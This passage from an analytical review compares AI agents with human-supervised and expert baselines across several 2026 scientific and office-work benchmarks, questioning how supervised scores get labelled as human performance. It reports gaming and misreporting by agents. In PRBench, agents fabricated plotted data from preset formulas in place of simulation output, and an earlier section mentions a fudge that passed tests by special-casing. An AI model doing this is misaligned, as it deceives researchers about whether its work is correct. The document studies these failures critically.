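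Counting issues also overstates the agent's independence. Ten out of 15 is two-thirds, but the last three rows, which cover α and the redesign, took more sessions than the other 12 combined. When discussing credit, Nguyen instead argues that contributions should count according to how irreplaceable they were. On that basis the physicist supplied "100% of the decisive architectural and physical judgments". This is true almost by definition if a judgement counts as decisive because the agent failed to make it.

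### Supervision or a better model

Nguyen's broadest conclusion is that whether the output was trustworthy depended mainly on the design of the supervision, not the capability of the model. The project supports the narrower claim that, with these models, the code would have been wrong if nobody had stepped in. It had only one supervisor and one agent set-up, so the results can't show how much supervision a better model would have needed. Nguyen also writes that agents would have to propose different designs and tell a good fit from a good explanation before they could close the gap. Those are capabilities, so a model that had them might not have needed the decisive interventions.

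CLAX-PT builds on CLAX, which offers a rough comparison. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to rebuild CLASS, a program that predicts the afterglow of the Big Bang. Mishra-Sharma, an Anthropic researcher who also worked on SHARP, was not an expert in this kind of software and gave the agent little guidance. The agent worked for a few days, and its program agreed with CLASS to within 1% on the main outputs.

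Without an expert supervisor, the agent spent hours on bugs that, in Mishra-Sharma's view, a cosmologist would have spotted instantly, and for a while it tested the code for only one set of parameters. The finished program still wasn't accurate enough everywhere for production use. CLAX shows that a capable model with a reference program can make substantial progress with little expert help, but the agent also achieved agreement within 1% with α = 0.27. The two projects also involved different calculations, so comparing them doesn't measure what an expert adds.

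Nguyen adapted the working method from a project with even less supervision. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, over nearly 2,000 sessions without active human intervention. Nguyen argues that tests were enough there because a compiler only has to produce the right output, whereas scientific software also has to produce it for the right reason. This slightly overstates the difference, since a compiler could also pass by treating the test programs as special cases, much as α treated one universe as a special case. In both fields, a fudge that passes the tests will usually fail on untested cases.

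Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject. This fits Nguyen's experience, in which a short phrase led to a complete redesign. But experts may also choose different tasks from novices, and the amount of work an agent does doesn't show whether the work is correct.

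Nguyen acknowledges another limit. The physicist stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the advice had little opportunity to make things worse. The record lists the agent's mistakes but contains no case in which the physicist's intuition was wrong or slower than leaving the agent alone. A fairer test would also have the physicist judge decisions when the agent was doing well, and would count how often the physicist wanted to change something that was already correct.

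The agents in this project were models available in April 2026, and Nguyen thinks larger models would not obviously solve the problem. Because the code and its history are public, a researcher could test this by restoring a version from the middle of the 33 sessions, giving it to a newer model, and seeing whether the generic prompt is enough.

Experts still direct newer models closely. Philcox used Claude models from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, along with Fable 5 and 5.1, for the numerical and algebraic work in the two-loop paper. The project took about 50 Claude Code sessions and more than 8,000 prompts, or roughly 160 per session. The calculation was new and much harder than rebuilding CLASS-PT. Without a record of the prompts, we can't tell how many were corrections to the physics and how many were just requests for the next result.

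## Workspace-Bench: experts who may use agents, reported as a human baseline

Workspace-Bench 1.0, published in the same month as Collider-Bench, has a similar supervised baseline for office work, with many more supervisors than the physics projects had. Tang and colleagues recruited 20 experts to do office tasks and let them use agents if they wanted. The experts met 80.7% of the grading criteria, far more than any agent met working alone. Tang and colleagues treat this gap as one between agents and people, although they did not test people without agents.

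### Office work spread over thousands of files

The benchmark has 388 tasks set in five simulated workspaces. Each workspace contains the folders of an imaginary worker, such as a logistics manager or a researcher, with about 4,100 files on average. Agents designed the folders and filled them with public documents, and language models wrote emails and meeting notes to connect the documents. Experts checked that the results were plausible. Then 25 annotators wrote the tasks, starting from real workflows that people had described in a questionnaire.

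The instructions are deliberately incomplete, so whoever does a task has to work out which files matter. A task needs 4.7 files on average, and they may sit among old drafts and misleadingly named folders. In a medium-difficulty example on Workspace-Bench's *Dataset* page, the task is to combine four files from the logistics manager's workspace, including a host's script, into a complete manual for hosting an event. One criterion is whether the manual fully covers the warm-up and opening.

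Annotators graded 14% of the tasks as easy, 53% as medium and 33% as hard, based on the skills they require. Easy tasks mainly involve finding files and using their contents. Medium tasks also require understanding how files relate to each other, and hard tasks require combining different formats or tracing which version of a document came from which. In one hard task, the product manager must turn transcripts, survey results, activity logs and customer data from a two-day strategy meeting into a slide deck.

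Each task has between 6 and 30 yes-or-no criteria, and the main score is the percentage met. About 55% of the criteria concern the content of the result, 25% concern basics such as file names and formats, and 20% concern how the work was done. Another AI agent grades the work using the submitted files and a log of the run.

### The scores

Both the experts and the agents worked on Workspace-Bench-Lite, 100 tasks chosen to have the same mix as the full benchmark. The experts received only the instructions and the workspace files, without the model answers or grading criteria, whereas the Collider-Bench physicist could see the target values.

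The gap between the experts and the best agent depends on which agents are included. The abstract gives the best agent's score as about 60%, which matches the main ranking of 15 combinations of harness and model. A longer appendix table of 28 combinations includes Opus 4.7, which scored 67.7% in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. That reduces the experts' lead from about 21 percentage points to 13. The table below shows some of the 28 combinations, with averages calculated from all of them. Hermes and DeepAgent are also harnesses.

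| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw | 80.0% | 67.3% | 62.5% | 67.7% |
| Opus 4.7 in Hermes | 68.6% | 66.9% | 63.1% | 66.0% |
| GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent | 63.0% | 62.5% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 in Claude Code | 53.1% | 52.9% | 52.7% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.4 in DeepAgent | 49.2% | 39.9% | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| Average of 28 agents | 60% | 51% | 41% | 49% |
| Experts who could use agents | Described only as stable | Described only as stable | Described only as stable | 80.7% |

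Tang and colleagues write that the experts did significantly better than autonomous agents on every tier. If the experts' scores really were stable, they would have been around 80% on easy tasks, where Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw also scored 80.0%. The claim holds for the weaker agents, but the experts may have had almost no lead over the best agent on easy tasks, while their lead on hard tasks would have been about 18 points. These comparisons rest on few tasks, since a set with the same mix as the full benchmark has only about 14 easy ones.

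The experts' score of 80.7% reflects the criteria they met, so it doesn't show how many tasks they completed. They could have missed a few criteria on every task and completed none perfectly, or failed some tasks entirely and completed about four-fifths of them. The appendix reports how often agents met every criterion, which Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw did on 24 of the 100 tasks, but there is no matching figure for the experts. Workspace-Bench's *Evaluation pipeline* page warns against reading too much into either measure without the other.

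The grading might also have been unfair to the experts. The grader checks an agent's process using the log of its run, and has instructions to fail any criterion it can't find enough evidence for. A person leaves no such log unless somebody records one. Tang and colleagues don't explain how they graded the experts on process, so some of the missing 19.3% could be work that the experts did properly but had no record of.

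### Why 80.7% is not a human score

The heading of the relevant finding accurately states that experts "collaborating with agents" outperform fully autonomous agents. The text below it first calls the result "human-in-the-loop execution", then "the human baseline", and concludes that there is a large gap between autonomous agents and "actual human capabilities". The abstract calls it "the human result", and the project's website refers only to "human performance", so someone who reads only the website would have no reason to suspect that the experts had agents.

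The conclusion about human capabilities would need a score for experts working alone, which is one of the four conditions in a full comparison and is missing here. The expert-with-agent score of 80.7% is compatible with unaided experts scoring 60%, in which case Opus 4.7 was already ahead of them. It is also compatible with their scoring 85%, if the agents mostly introduced mistakes that the experts didn't catch.

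CentaurEval tested developers both with and without AI. Reporting their AI-assisted score as a human score would have overstated their unaided performance by about 65%.

If agents helped the experts in Workspace-Bench too, the "human baseline" label makes autonomous agents look further behind people than they are. The label could also mislead readers as agents' scores rise. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 68.7% and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max 67.7% on "WorkSpaceBench", presumably the same benchmark. AnotherWrapper's *Workspace Bench* (2026), an index of published scores, also lists Qwen3.8-Max at 67.7%. Neither source gives the set of tasks or the grader, so the scores may not be comparable with the original ones. If a future agent reaches 81%, people will probably say that it has overtaken humans at office work. But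 if the experts used agents, it will only have matched people helped by agents from early 2026, and it may have overtaken unaided people long before.

Another problem with treating these scores as a measure of what people can do at work is that the experts had to find their way around an imaginary colleague's folders. Real employees usually know where their files are and why there are three versions of a report. Even a test of experts without agents would therefore measure how well people handle an unfamiliar workspace. That is a reasonable comparison for a newly installed agent, but it probably understates what a settled employee can do.

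### What the experts may have added

The results do support the narrower claim that experts with access to agents did better on these tasks than the tested agents did alone. The lead is probably too large to be due to chance. As a rough illustration, if scores varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 100 tasks would have a standard error of 3 points. The difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 4 points, and a 13-point lead would be about three times that.

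How much the experts added depends on which agents they used, and Tang and colleagues don't name them. An expert who reached 80.7% with Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw, which scored 67.7% alone, would have added 13 points. GPT-5.4 scored at most 52.9% in any of the four harnesses, so an expert who reached 80.7% with it would have added about 28 points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose best score was 38.7%, the expert would have added 42 points. The experts could also have used agents that weren't in the test.

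Some of the added value may have required very little expertise. Tang and colleagues give detailed results for five hard tasks, each attempted by 28 combinations of harness and model. In 26 of these 140 attempts, the agent met none of the criteria. Since many criteria check only basics such as the file name, a score of zero often suggests that the agent delivered nothing usable. Anyone who opened the folder would notice this and run the agent again, and a simple program could do the same.

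Picking the best of several attempts could help even more. On the strategy meeting task, the average agent met fewer than 4 of the 25 criteria, but GLM-5.1 in OpenClaw met 21. Together, the best attempts at each of the five tasks met 94 of 104 criteria, or 90%, higher than the experts' overall score. An expert choosing between attempts couldn't do quite this well, because they wouldn't see the grades. The experts' scores on these five tasks also haven't been published. Still, someone who ran a few agents and could recognise the best slide deck might have improved their score a lot without making any slides.

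This explanation works less well for the strongest agents. Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw met at least 30% of the criteria on 90 of the 100 tasks, so an expert would usually have had to improve work that was already partly right. The most common errors across all agents were missing content and faulty reasoning, such as wrong totals. Correcting these errors takes more knowledge of the job than noticing that a folder is empty.

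Tang and colleagues also conclude that human intervention remains "indispensable" for high-quality results on complex tasks. The experiment doesn't quite show this either, because they didn't compare the experts with a cheaper substitute, such as a second agent that checks the first one's work.

### Why the experts' scores may have held up

According to Tang and colleagues, the experts did about as well on hard tasks as on easy ones because people are inherently able to see how files are related. They add that people's reasoning and planning "naturally meet the threshold" for hard tasks.

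But some agents were just as steady. Between easy and hard tasks, the score for GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent fell by only 1.4 points, and the score for GPT-5.4 in Claude Code fell by 0.4. GPT-5.4's score fell by almost 19 points in DeepAgent, so steadiness seems to depend on the combination of model and harness. An expert who relied on one of the steady agents and corrected a similar share of its mistakes at each difficulty level would also have had steady scores, without being especially good at hard tasks.

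The time experts spent could also explain the result. Tang and colleagues report neither a time limit for the experts nor how long they took. If the experts could take as long as they needed, they may have kept the same score on harder tasks by working longer, for example three hours instead of 20 minutes.

The tiers may not measure what people find difficult. Combining a chart in a slide deck with the spreadsheet behind it counts as hard because it involves different formats, but most office workers do this routinely. Tang and colleagues take the steady decline in the agents' scores as evidence that the tiers are sound. By the same reasoning, the lack of a decline in the experts' scores would be evidence that the tiers are a poor measure of difficulty for people.

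A more awkward possibility is that some of the 20 experts helped write the tasks, perhaps in the same workspaces they later searched. In the acknowledgements, Tang and colleagues thank a single "data annotation team" for both building the tasks and carrying out the human tests. Someone who already knew which report was out of date would have a particular advantage on hard tasks, where tracing versions matters most. Tang and colleagues don't say whether they kept the task writers and the test takers separate.

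To test the proposed explanation, experts who hadn't seen the workspaces would need to do the tasks without agents while someone recorded their time. If their scores and times stayed level across the tiers, it would be reasonable to attribute that to something about people.

### Twenty experts instead of one solution

With 20 experts instead of Collider-Bench's single solution per task, researchers could estimate how much results vary from person to person. Readers could then see whether 80.7% is a typical score or the average of a few excellent scores and several poor ones. If individual experts ranged from 60% to 95%, the best autonomous agent might already have outperformed some of them.

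Whether this estimate can be made depends on which experts did which tasks. If the 20 experts shared the 100 tasks without overlap, each did about five. An expert with a low average might then have been less skilled or had harder tasks, and there would be no good way to tell which. Having at least two experts do each task would solve this. Tang and colleagues don't describe how they divided the work or report any measure of the spread between experts, so they have not yet used Workspace-Bench's main advantage over a single solution.

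A larger group makes the average more robust. If 20 experts shared the tasks evenly, one careless expert would lower the result by a few points at most, whereas the pass threshold in Collider-Bench depends entirely on the worst of ten reproductions.

Readers know even less about how the Workspace-Bench experts worked than about how the Collider-Bench physicist did. One expert may have written every document and used an agent only to search for files, while another may have handed over the whole task and checked the result. Both would count equally towards the 80.7%. Openly allowing agents avoids the problem of undisclosed AI use in human-only baselines, but only if researchers record how people used them.

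Even a record of who used agents wouldn't show how much the agents helped. People tend to ask for help with tasks they find difficult, so the tasks done with agents might have lower scores even if the agents improved the result on every one. The experts who used agents most might also have been the best at directing them. To avoid both problems, researchers would have to decide at random which tasks each expert could use an agent for.

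## Human help at set points or in set amounts

The Workspace-Bench experts could use agents however they liked. In three other projects from 2026, researchers decided in advance what the human would do. ParetoRSI-Gym has a person make one decision in an agent's work, AutoBenchmark gives an agent different amounts of human direction, and Trainee-Bench gives an agent hints prepared by people who know the task.

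### Handing over one decision

In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can choose good training data for other language models. The agent starts with a small base model, which has learned from a large body of text but still needs training for particular uses. Over five rounds, the agent tries to improve the model at maths, science, medicine, finance and code.

In each round, the agent reads the model's latest scores and wrong answers on a set of practice tests. It then searches Hugging Face, a public library of datasets, and downloads what looks useful. In the commit step, it chooses which entries to train on (at most 40,000 entries and 15 million tokens), which earlier version of the model to start from, and settings such as the learning rate. The software trains the model and returns new practice scores, and the agent updates its notes before the next round.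 The final scores come from separate questions that the agent never sees.

In the supervised version, the agent searches and downloads as usual, but a person reviews the entries and decides which ones to use. The token budget, training process and tests stay the same. The table compares the results with the best of the three main agents on each base model. The last column is a plain average of the five scores.

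| Base model | Who chose the data | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Nobody (no training) | 65.3 | 31.9 | 39.4 | 24.5 | 65.0 | 45.2 |
| | Opus 5 in Claude Code | 61.0 | 33.3 | 43.7 | 24.5 | 71.9 | 46.9 |
| | Human | 72.5 | 25.9 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 66.0 | 46.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Nobody (no training) | 38.9 | 27.7 | 23.7 | 17.6 | 26.7 | 26.9 |
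| | Opus 5 in Claude Code | 34.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 | 19.6 | 39.3 | 32.2 |
| | Human | 65.7 | 19.7 | 39.7 | 20.0 | 50.5 | 39.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Nobody (no training) | 71.1 | 22.7 | 32.4 | 18.3 | 48.0 | 38.5 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 69.5 | 24.9 | 30.4 | 19.0 | 49.9 | 38.7 |
| | Human | 68.0 | 24.4 | 32.9 | 24.3 | 48.9 | 39.7 |

Wang and colleagues write that human supervision on average "matches or exceeds the strongest agent" on every base model, and conclude that humans remain crucial. The human's lead averages 2.5 points across all 15 scores, but it falls to about half a point without Ministral's maths score, where the human was 31 points ahead. In science, the human did worse than the agent on all three models, and worse than no training on two of them.

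Wang and colleagues mention only "a human" and don't report how many people took part, what they knew, how long they spent, or how many runs or rounds they supervised. The agents' scores are averages over three training seeds (repeats with different random choices). Most scores on Qwen varied by one to three points between seeds, so the small differences in the averages for Qwen and Olmo may be noise. The 31-point difference is much too large to be noise between seeds, but it could still depend on one lucky choice of dataset.

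The paper also includes a stronger agent than any in the comparison. In a separate experiment on Qwen, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Max running in Codex raised the average by 4.3 points with no human involved, whereas the human raised it by 1.3. This was only one run, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a human is crucial.

A person might help by reading the data. In 49 of 50 logged rounds, the agents chose their training entries without reading any of them in full. In an Opus 5 run on Olmo, for example, the agent picked short maths solutions so that more would fit in the budget, and the model's maths score fell by 20.1 points. In the next round, the agent switched to long solutions, and the score recovered with a seventh as many entries. A person who knew how these models learn might have chosen long solutions from the start. An agent told to read 50 entries before choosing might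 have done so too, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

This design narrows down where the human contributed, because the person didn't search for data or write the notes, but the boundary isn't fully clear. The commit step also includes choosing the starting model and the training settings, and Wang and colleagues don't explain who made those choices in the supervised runs. If the person supervised several rounds, their selections would also have changed the practice scores, and therefore what the agent searched for next. A cleaner test would give the person and the agent the same downloaded data, then train one model on the person's selection and one on the agent's.

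### From one sentence to detailed direction

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how much direction an agent needs to write a good benchmark. Their system, AutoBenchmark, has Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 write ten research tasks and revise them over ten iterations. In each iteration, other models attempt the tasks, and the agent sees some of their answers and scores.

The aim is a hard benchmark with low scores, but an agent could easily get low scores by writing impossible tasks. It must therefore supply a reference solution that earns at least 90% of the marks. Five judges must also approve the benchmark, based on criteria such as whether the tasks are feasible and useful. Each revision starts from the hardest version so far that all five approved. The judges are also Muse Spark, the model that wrote the tasks, so the quality control relies heavily on that model.

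There are four levels of human input:

- **None.** The agent chooses what to measure and how.
- **One sentence.** A person states what the benchmark should target.
- **A detailed plan.** A person writes a full specification and selects the source material.
- **A detailed plan and advice during the run.** A person also looks at the results of an iteration and writes what the agent should do next.

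Li and colleagues tried these levels on three subjects. Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can tell if a scientist's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. SilentTrain Bench tests whether a model can repair training code that runs without errors but gives poor results. The table shows scores for two models whose answers the agent never saw, so the agent couldn't tailor the tasks to their weaknesses.

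| Human input | Benchmark | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent's own choice | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Rebuttal | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed plan | Rebuttal | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Graveyard | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Detailed plan | Graveyard | 52 | 84.4 |
| Detailed plan | SilentTrain | 83.8 | Not reported |
| Detailed plan and advice | SilentTrain | 48.8 | Not reported |

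For Nemotron, a one-sentence goal barely changed the Rebuttal Bench score and lowered the Graveyard score by about 5 points. The detailed plans lowered the scores by a further 42 and 23 points, so the benefit seems to come mostly from specific direction. However, the detailed plans also came with hand-picked sources, so either the direction or the sources could be responsible. Li and colleagues could have separated the two by giving an agent the sources with only the one-sentence goal.

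The curve's zero point is also weak because it comes from a single autonomous run, reused for both subjects, in which the agent picked its own topic. Moving from no input to one sentence therefore changes the topic as well as the amount of help. For Opus 5, that step lowered the Rebuttal Bench score by 15 points, but we can't tell how much of the drop was due to the human's sentence rather than the new topic.

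The size of the effect also depends on which model is tested. On Graveyard Bench, the detailed plan lowered Opus 5's score by only 6 points, so a human's plan that makes a benchmark much harder for a small model may make it only slightly harder for a strong one.

The best evidence is on advice given during a run, because Li and colleagues split one run into two copies. SilentTrain Bench had stalled by the fifth iteration, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92. One copy continued unaided, while in the other a person told the agent to give the solver a job lasting several hours, to build the environment from complete files instead of excerpts, and to grade by testing how the repaired code behaves. Both copies had the same agent, history, subject and sources, so the different outcomes are much easier to credit to the advice. SHARP's message counts lacked such a comparison.

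There was only one such split, so some of the 35-point difference for Nemotron could be luck. The unaided copy also received no generic prompt to reconsider its approach, like the one that apparently failed in CLAX-PT, so we can't tell whether the agent needed the person's ideas or just needed to be told to reconsider.

### Hints at several levels

In Trainee-Bench, an agent acts as a new employee at a simulated company. It must find missing information by reading files or asking simulated colleagues, and its score is the share of checkpoints it completes. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o increasingly helpful hints on some of the hard tasks, and its average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. Repeated attempts to learn from its own experience added only 0.04.

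They describe the hints for two of these tasks. In the first, the agent has to choose advertising channels that reach as many target customers as possible within a budget. In the second, it has to plan a team event around people's availability and travel distances.

| Task | Hint | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | None | 0.31 |
| | The correct figures for where target customers are | 0.62 |
| | Treat the choice as a knapsack problem | 0.85 |
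| | Both of the above | 1.00 |
| Team event | None | 0.17 |
| | The valid dates and all the data files | 0.72 |
| | Also which data to use, and how to get distances from the map | 0.72 |
| | Also the full strategy, including trying every possible date | 0.72 |

In a knapsack problem, the aim is to pick the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. Here, the items are advertising channels and the limit is the budget. An agent that recognises this can use a known algorithm.

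The advertising hints aren't really successive tiers, because the agent got the knapsack hint without the correct figures. This makes the test more informative, since it shows the effect of each hint alone and of both together. The figures alone added 0.31 and the knapsack hint alone added 0.54, which sum to 0.85, but together they added only 0.69. Each hint added less when the agent already had the other, so even here no single number describes how much one hint contributed.

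On the team event, the first hint produced all the improvement. Fu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to inaccurate calculations, which further strategic advice didn't fix. They report a clear positive relationship between guidance and performance, which holds on average but not for this task.

Some of the hints also gave GPT-4o information it was supposed to find itself, namely the customer figures in heatmap images and the valid dates in a calendar. The higher score therefore reflects the work of the person who supplied this information as well as the agent's response to advice.

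This makes the comparison with self-improvement rather unfair. In the main self-improvement test, which also gave GPT-4o a gain of 0.04 on hard tasks, the agent learned which checkpoints it had missed on one day and faced new versions of the tasks the next. It had to work out lessons that would carry over, whereas the hints applied directly to the task in front of it. The sample of tasks may also be very small. Fu and colleagues don't report how many there were beyond the two published ones, which average 0.24 without hints and 0.86 with the fullest hints, close to the overall figures.

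Fu and colleagues tested several newer models but gave hints only to GPT-4o, a very old model from May 2024. Without hints, GPT-4o scored 0.19 across the benchmark's hard tasks, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.56. Current models may not need some of the advice that helped GPT-4o so much.

### A newer test of written hints

Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, ran a better-controlled test on three much newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The agent must measure how well a material conducts and stores heat by designing up to four heating experiments and fitting the results with a simulator. In 38 of the tasks, the simulator leaves out some real physics, such as conductivity changing with temperature.

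For each property, the agent gives a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. The score is the width of the range plus 40 times any distance by which the range misses the true value, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Lower scores are better.

Weston and colleagues added one of three hints to the prompt:

- **General practice.** Check whether the data can determine the answer, whether the errors show a pattern, and whether the simulation is fine enough.
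- **Caution.** Widen the ranges to allow for a faulty simulator.
- **Strategy.** Find conditions where the simulator is accurate, confirm that it fits, and base the answer on those data.

The caution hint had no effect, and general practice slightly helped only Opus. The strategy hint improved Opus's score by a factor of 2.5, Sonnet's by 1.6 and Haiku's by 1.8. But the share of ranges that contained the true value rose by only 4 percentage points for Opus, to about 66%, 0 for Sonnet and 7 for Haiku. The models' estimates got closer to the true value, but their ranges also got narrower, so the ranges still often missed it.

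The strategy worked best when it consisted of one action. Gentle heating of the sample solved the problem of changing conductivity for Opus and Sonnet. It didn't help when the sample contained a hidden glued joint, because the agent then had to reason about temperatures at different positions.

Weston and colleagues took the strategy in their hint from GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on the same tasks, so they might have unintentionally tailored the hint to those tasks. To check, they published a plan for the analysis, generated new tasks and gave the models the same hint. The scores improved by factors of 2.2, 1.7 and 1.7. Such a check would be much harder with a live expert, who would remember the first set of tasks and might give different advice the second time.

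They also tested the models without hints but with longer reasoning. At its second-highest reasoning setting, Opus scored 28 times better than at its default setting, and 97% of its ranges contained the true value. It wrote about 47,000 tokens per task instead of 3,500 and cost $1.54 instead of $0.14. On these tasks, extra reasoning therefore helped far more than being told the strategy.

In a supervised baseline, an expert's correction can look essential even when the agent would have found it with a larger reasoning budget. But extra reasoning produced no detectable improvement in the older Sonnet 4.5 or two open models. Weston and colleagues didn't combine the hints with higher reasoning settings, so we don't know whether the strategy would still have helped Opus at those settings.

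### Written hints as a substitute for an expert

Unlike the live supervision in Collider-Bench, written hints let researchers give every model exactly the same help. Researchers can also reuse a hint on a new model to see whether it still makes a difference, which they can't learn from an old supervised score.

However, the same hint can affect models differently. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested hints on six systems that had to choose the next action in household tasks. A general reminder to consider dependencies changed success rates by between −2.8% and +5.2%. Adding an example, in which a mug must be heated before it goes on the table, raised one system's success rate from 41.7% to 58.3% but lowered the best system's from 89.7% to 85.3%. Advice that a weak agent needs may distract a strong one, and a live expert could notice this and stop giving the advice.

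Hints also depend on the writer already knowing where agents go wrong. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulated lamp-making job based on a model's attempt at the real job. The hint contained much of what that model had to discover for itself, such as where to buy parts and who could wire them. Over five random versions of the simulation, an agent using OpenAI's Sol made an average of 9.2 lamps per trial with the hint (95% interval 7.4 to 11.2) and 1.0 without it (0.0 to 2.6). This is strong evidence that the information was valuable. But an expert who is new to a task doesn't have a record of an earlier attempt, so a hint like this may overstate what they could contribute.

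The other weakness is that hints written in advance can't correct a mistake their writer didn't expect. A person watching GPT-4o plan the team event could have stopped giving strategic advice and corrected the calculations. *InquiTree* (2026), which tests agents on sequences of research decisions, partly solves this by providing four hints for each step. Each invalid move releases the next hint, and the last hint gives the answer. Researchers can then measure how much help an agent needed, but the hints still lead only to the benchmark's expected step.

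A language model playing the expert could respond to anything and would be cheap to rerun. *From Tasks to Turns* (2026) compared simulated expert guidance with simulated guidance from an ordinary user. Expert-style guidance gave better results on command-line tasks (81% against 71%) but slightly worse results on a set of code repairs (98.6% against 100%). However, a simulated expert is limited to its model's knowledge. If agents fail because models lack a particular physicist's judgement, the simulated expert may lack it too.

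The best form of human help depends on the research question. Handing one decision to a person, as in ParetoRSI-Gym, helps show where a person makes a difference, but only for the decision the researchers picked. Graded direction can show how much help is needed, as long as each level adds only one thing and the task stays the same. Written hints are best for comparing models or repeating a result.

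The split run in AutoBenchmark suggests a way to combine these approaches. Researchers could stop an agent at a difficult decision and copy the run several times. One copy would continue unaided, another would get a larger reasoning budget, and others would get a generic prompt, a written hint or a live expert. If the written hint worked as well as the expert, future tests could use the hint instead. If only the expert's copy recovered, researchers could see from the transcript what the hint had left out.

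## Human work without an agent as the reference

Using an expert who works alone as the reference, rather than one who supervises an agent, seems to simplify the comparison because the reference then doesn't depend on an agent. It could also provide the expert-alone score that researchers need to divide the credit for a supervised result between expert and agent. In practice, researchers often use the expert's work in ways that don't produce a score, and the people they do score may have had help from AI.

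### Thirty physics papers as an answer key

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) turns 30 published physics papers into tests for agents. The papers cover 11 subfields, including plasma physics and quantum optics, and their main results come from substantial computation. More than 20 research groups at Peking University contributed tasks. For each paper, experts wrote their own code, reproduced the key figures and tables, and saved the numbers as reference values. They also wrote a rubric listing what a correct solution must contain and how much each part counts. Another expert checked the numbers, code and rubric against the paper.

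The agent receives the paper and a description of the required output, and has to write the code from scratch. When it finishes, a grading agent compares its work with the experts'. The best system, GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, got these scores, averaged over three runs per task:

| What the grader assesses | Weight | Score | Points towards the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the method | 5% | 78% | 3.9 |
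| Correctness of the code | 30% | 43% | 12.9 |
| Accuracy of the numbers | 60% | 21% | 12.6 |
| Delivery of all required files | 5% | 92% | 4.6 |
| Total | 100% | | 34.0 |

Nearly two-thirds of the points in the 34% score came from something other than getting the numbers right, so the score doesn't mean that a third of a reproduction was completed. An agent that got none of the numbers right could still score up to 40%. Qiu and colleagues therefore also counted how often an agent scored above 90% on all four parts at once, which no agent did on any paper.

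Some agents fabricated data. In one task, the agent had to simulate a chain of interacting quantum particles by sweeping back and forth along it to improve the solution. Its program only repeated the warm-up stage, and its plotting scripts drew curves from formulas with preset constants instead of the simulation's output. Some results were wrong by orders of magnitude.

Agents also often described a method correctly but coded it wrongly. In a task about laser pulses, the agent left out a reordering step before a Fourier transform, which moved the pulse outside the time window and left almost nothing to plot. In a nuclear physics task, the agent solved a simpler equation than the paper's. The overall binding energies were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, far more than the tolerance of 0.5 MeV.

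As in Collider-Bench, conventions caused trouble. One older paper used k for the strength of the force between quarks. The agent had switched to a modern formulation with a parameter called κ, and it mistook the paper's k for κ. In other tasks, agents chose workable methods but ran out of memory or time.

Most of the coding mistakes produced no error message. The agents had the full paper and its images, so they could presumably have compared their curves with the published ones, but Qiu and colleagues found that they almost never traced a strange result back to its cause. This is some evidence that autonomous agents need more than the access to the answer that the Collider-Bench physicist had. However, reading values off a figure is harder than comparing two columns of numbers, and the models behind these agents date from early 2026 or before.

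### Why an answer key gives no expert score

The experts' reproductions in PRBench show that the tasks are possible and supply the correct numbers. They can't show how well an expert would do on the test, because they define full marks and scoring them would mean comparing them with themselves.

The experts also worked under different conditions. Agents had between 13 minutes and six hours, depending on the task, and between 2 and 8 GB of memory. Qiu and colleagues chose computations that can run within a few hours, but an expert may need weeks to write a program that runs in an hour. They don't report how long the experts took, how many attempts they made, or whether they used AI. They call the reference solutions "human-validated", but that term would also fit code that an agent wrote and a physicist checked.

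To get a human score, researchers would have to give the paper to a physicist who hadn't worked on the task, with the same limits as the agent and no access to the reference solution. That physicist might well score below 90% on some papers, especially those that leave numerical details unstated. Without this score, we can't tell how much of the agents' 66% shortfall reflects weak agents and how much reflects tasks that nobody could finish in the time allowed. Collider-Bench is more informative here, because its supervised reproductions have their own error against CMS's published yields.

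Using an expert's solution as the answer key has another drawback. If the expert misread the paper and the checker missed the mistake, an agent that read the paper correctly would lose marks.

Nobody seems to have published PRBench scores for newer models, but a harder test of physics research appeared in November. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists wrote based on their own research. The agent gets a brief like one a professor might give at the start of a project, rather than a paper to reproduce, and must choose a method, compute the results and write a manuscript. To pass, it has to get the numbers right and meet every essential requirement in the rubric. The best of the 26 combinations of model and settings tested passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%.

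This isn't comparable with PRBench's 34%, which includes partial credit. It also lacks a human score under the same conditions. You and colleagues used the same agent to grade the original authors' papers, but as a check on the grader. Those authors report spending an average of about 270 days per project, and they wrote the rubrics after learning how the project turned out. Reviewers looked for rubrics containing "real physics insight that only someone who has conducted the research would possess". Another competent physicist might therefore also fail some of these tasks.

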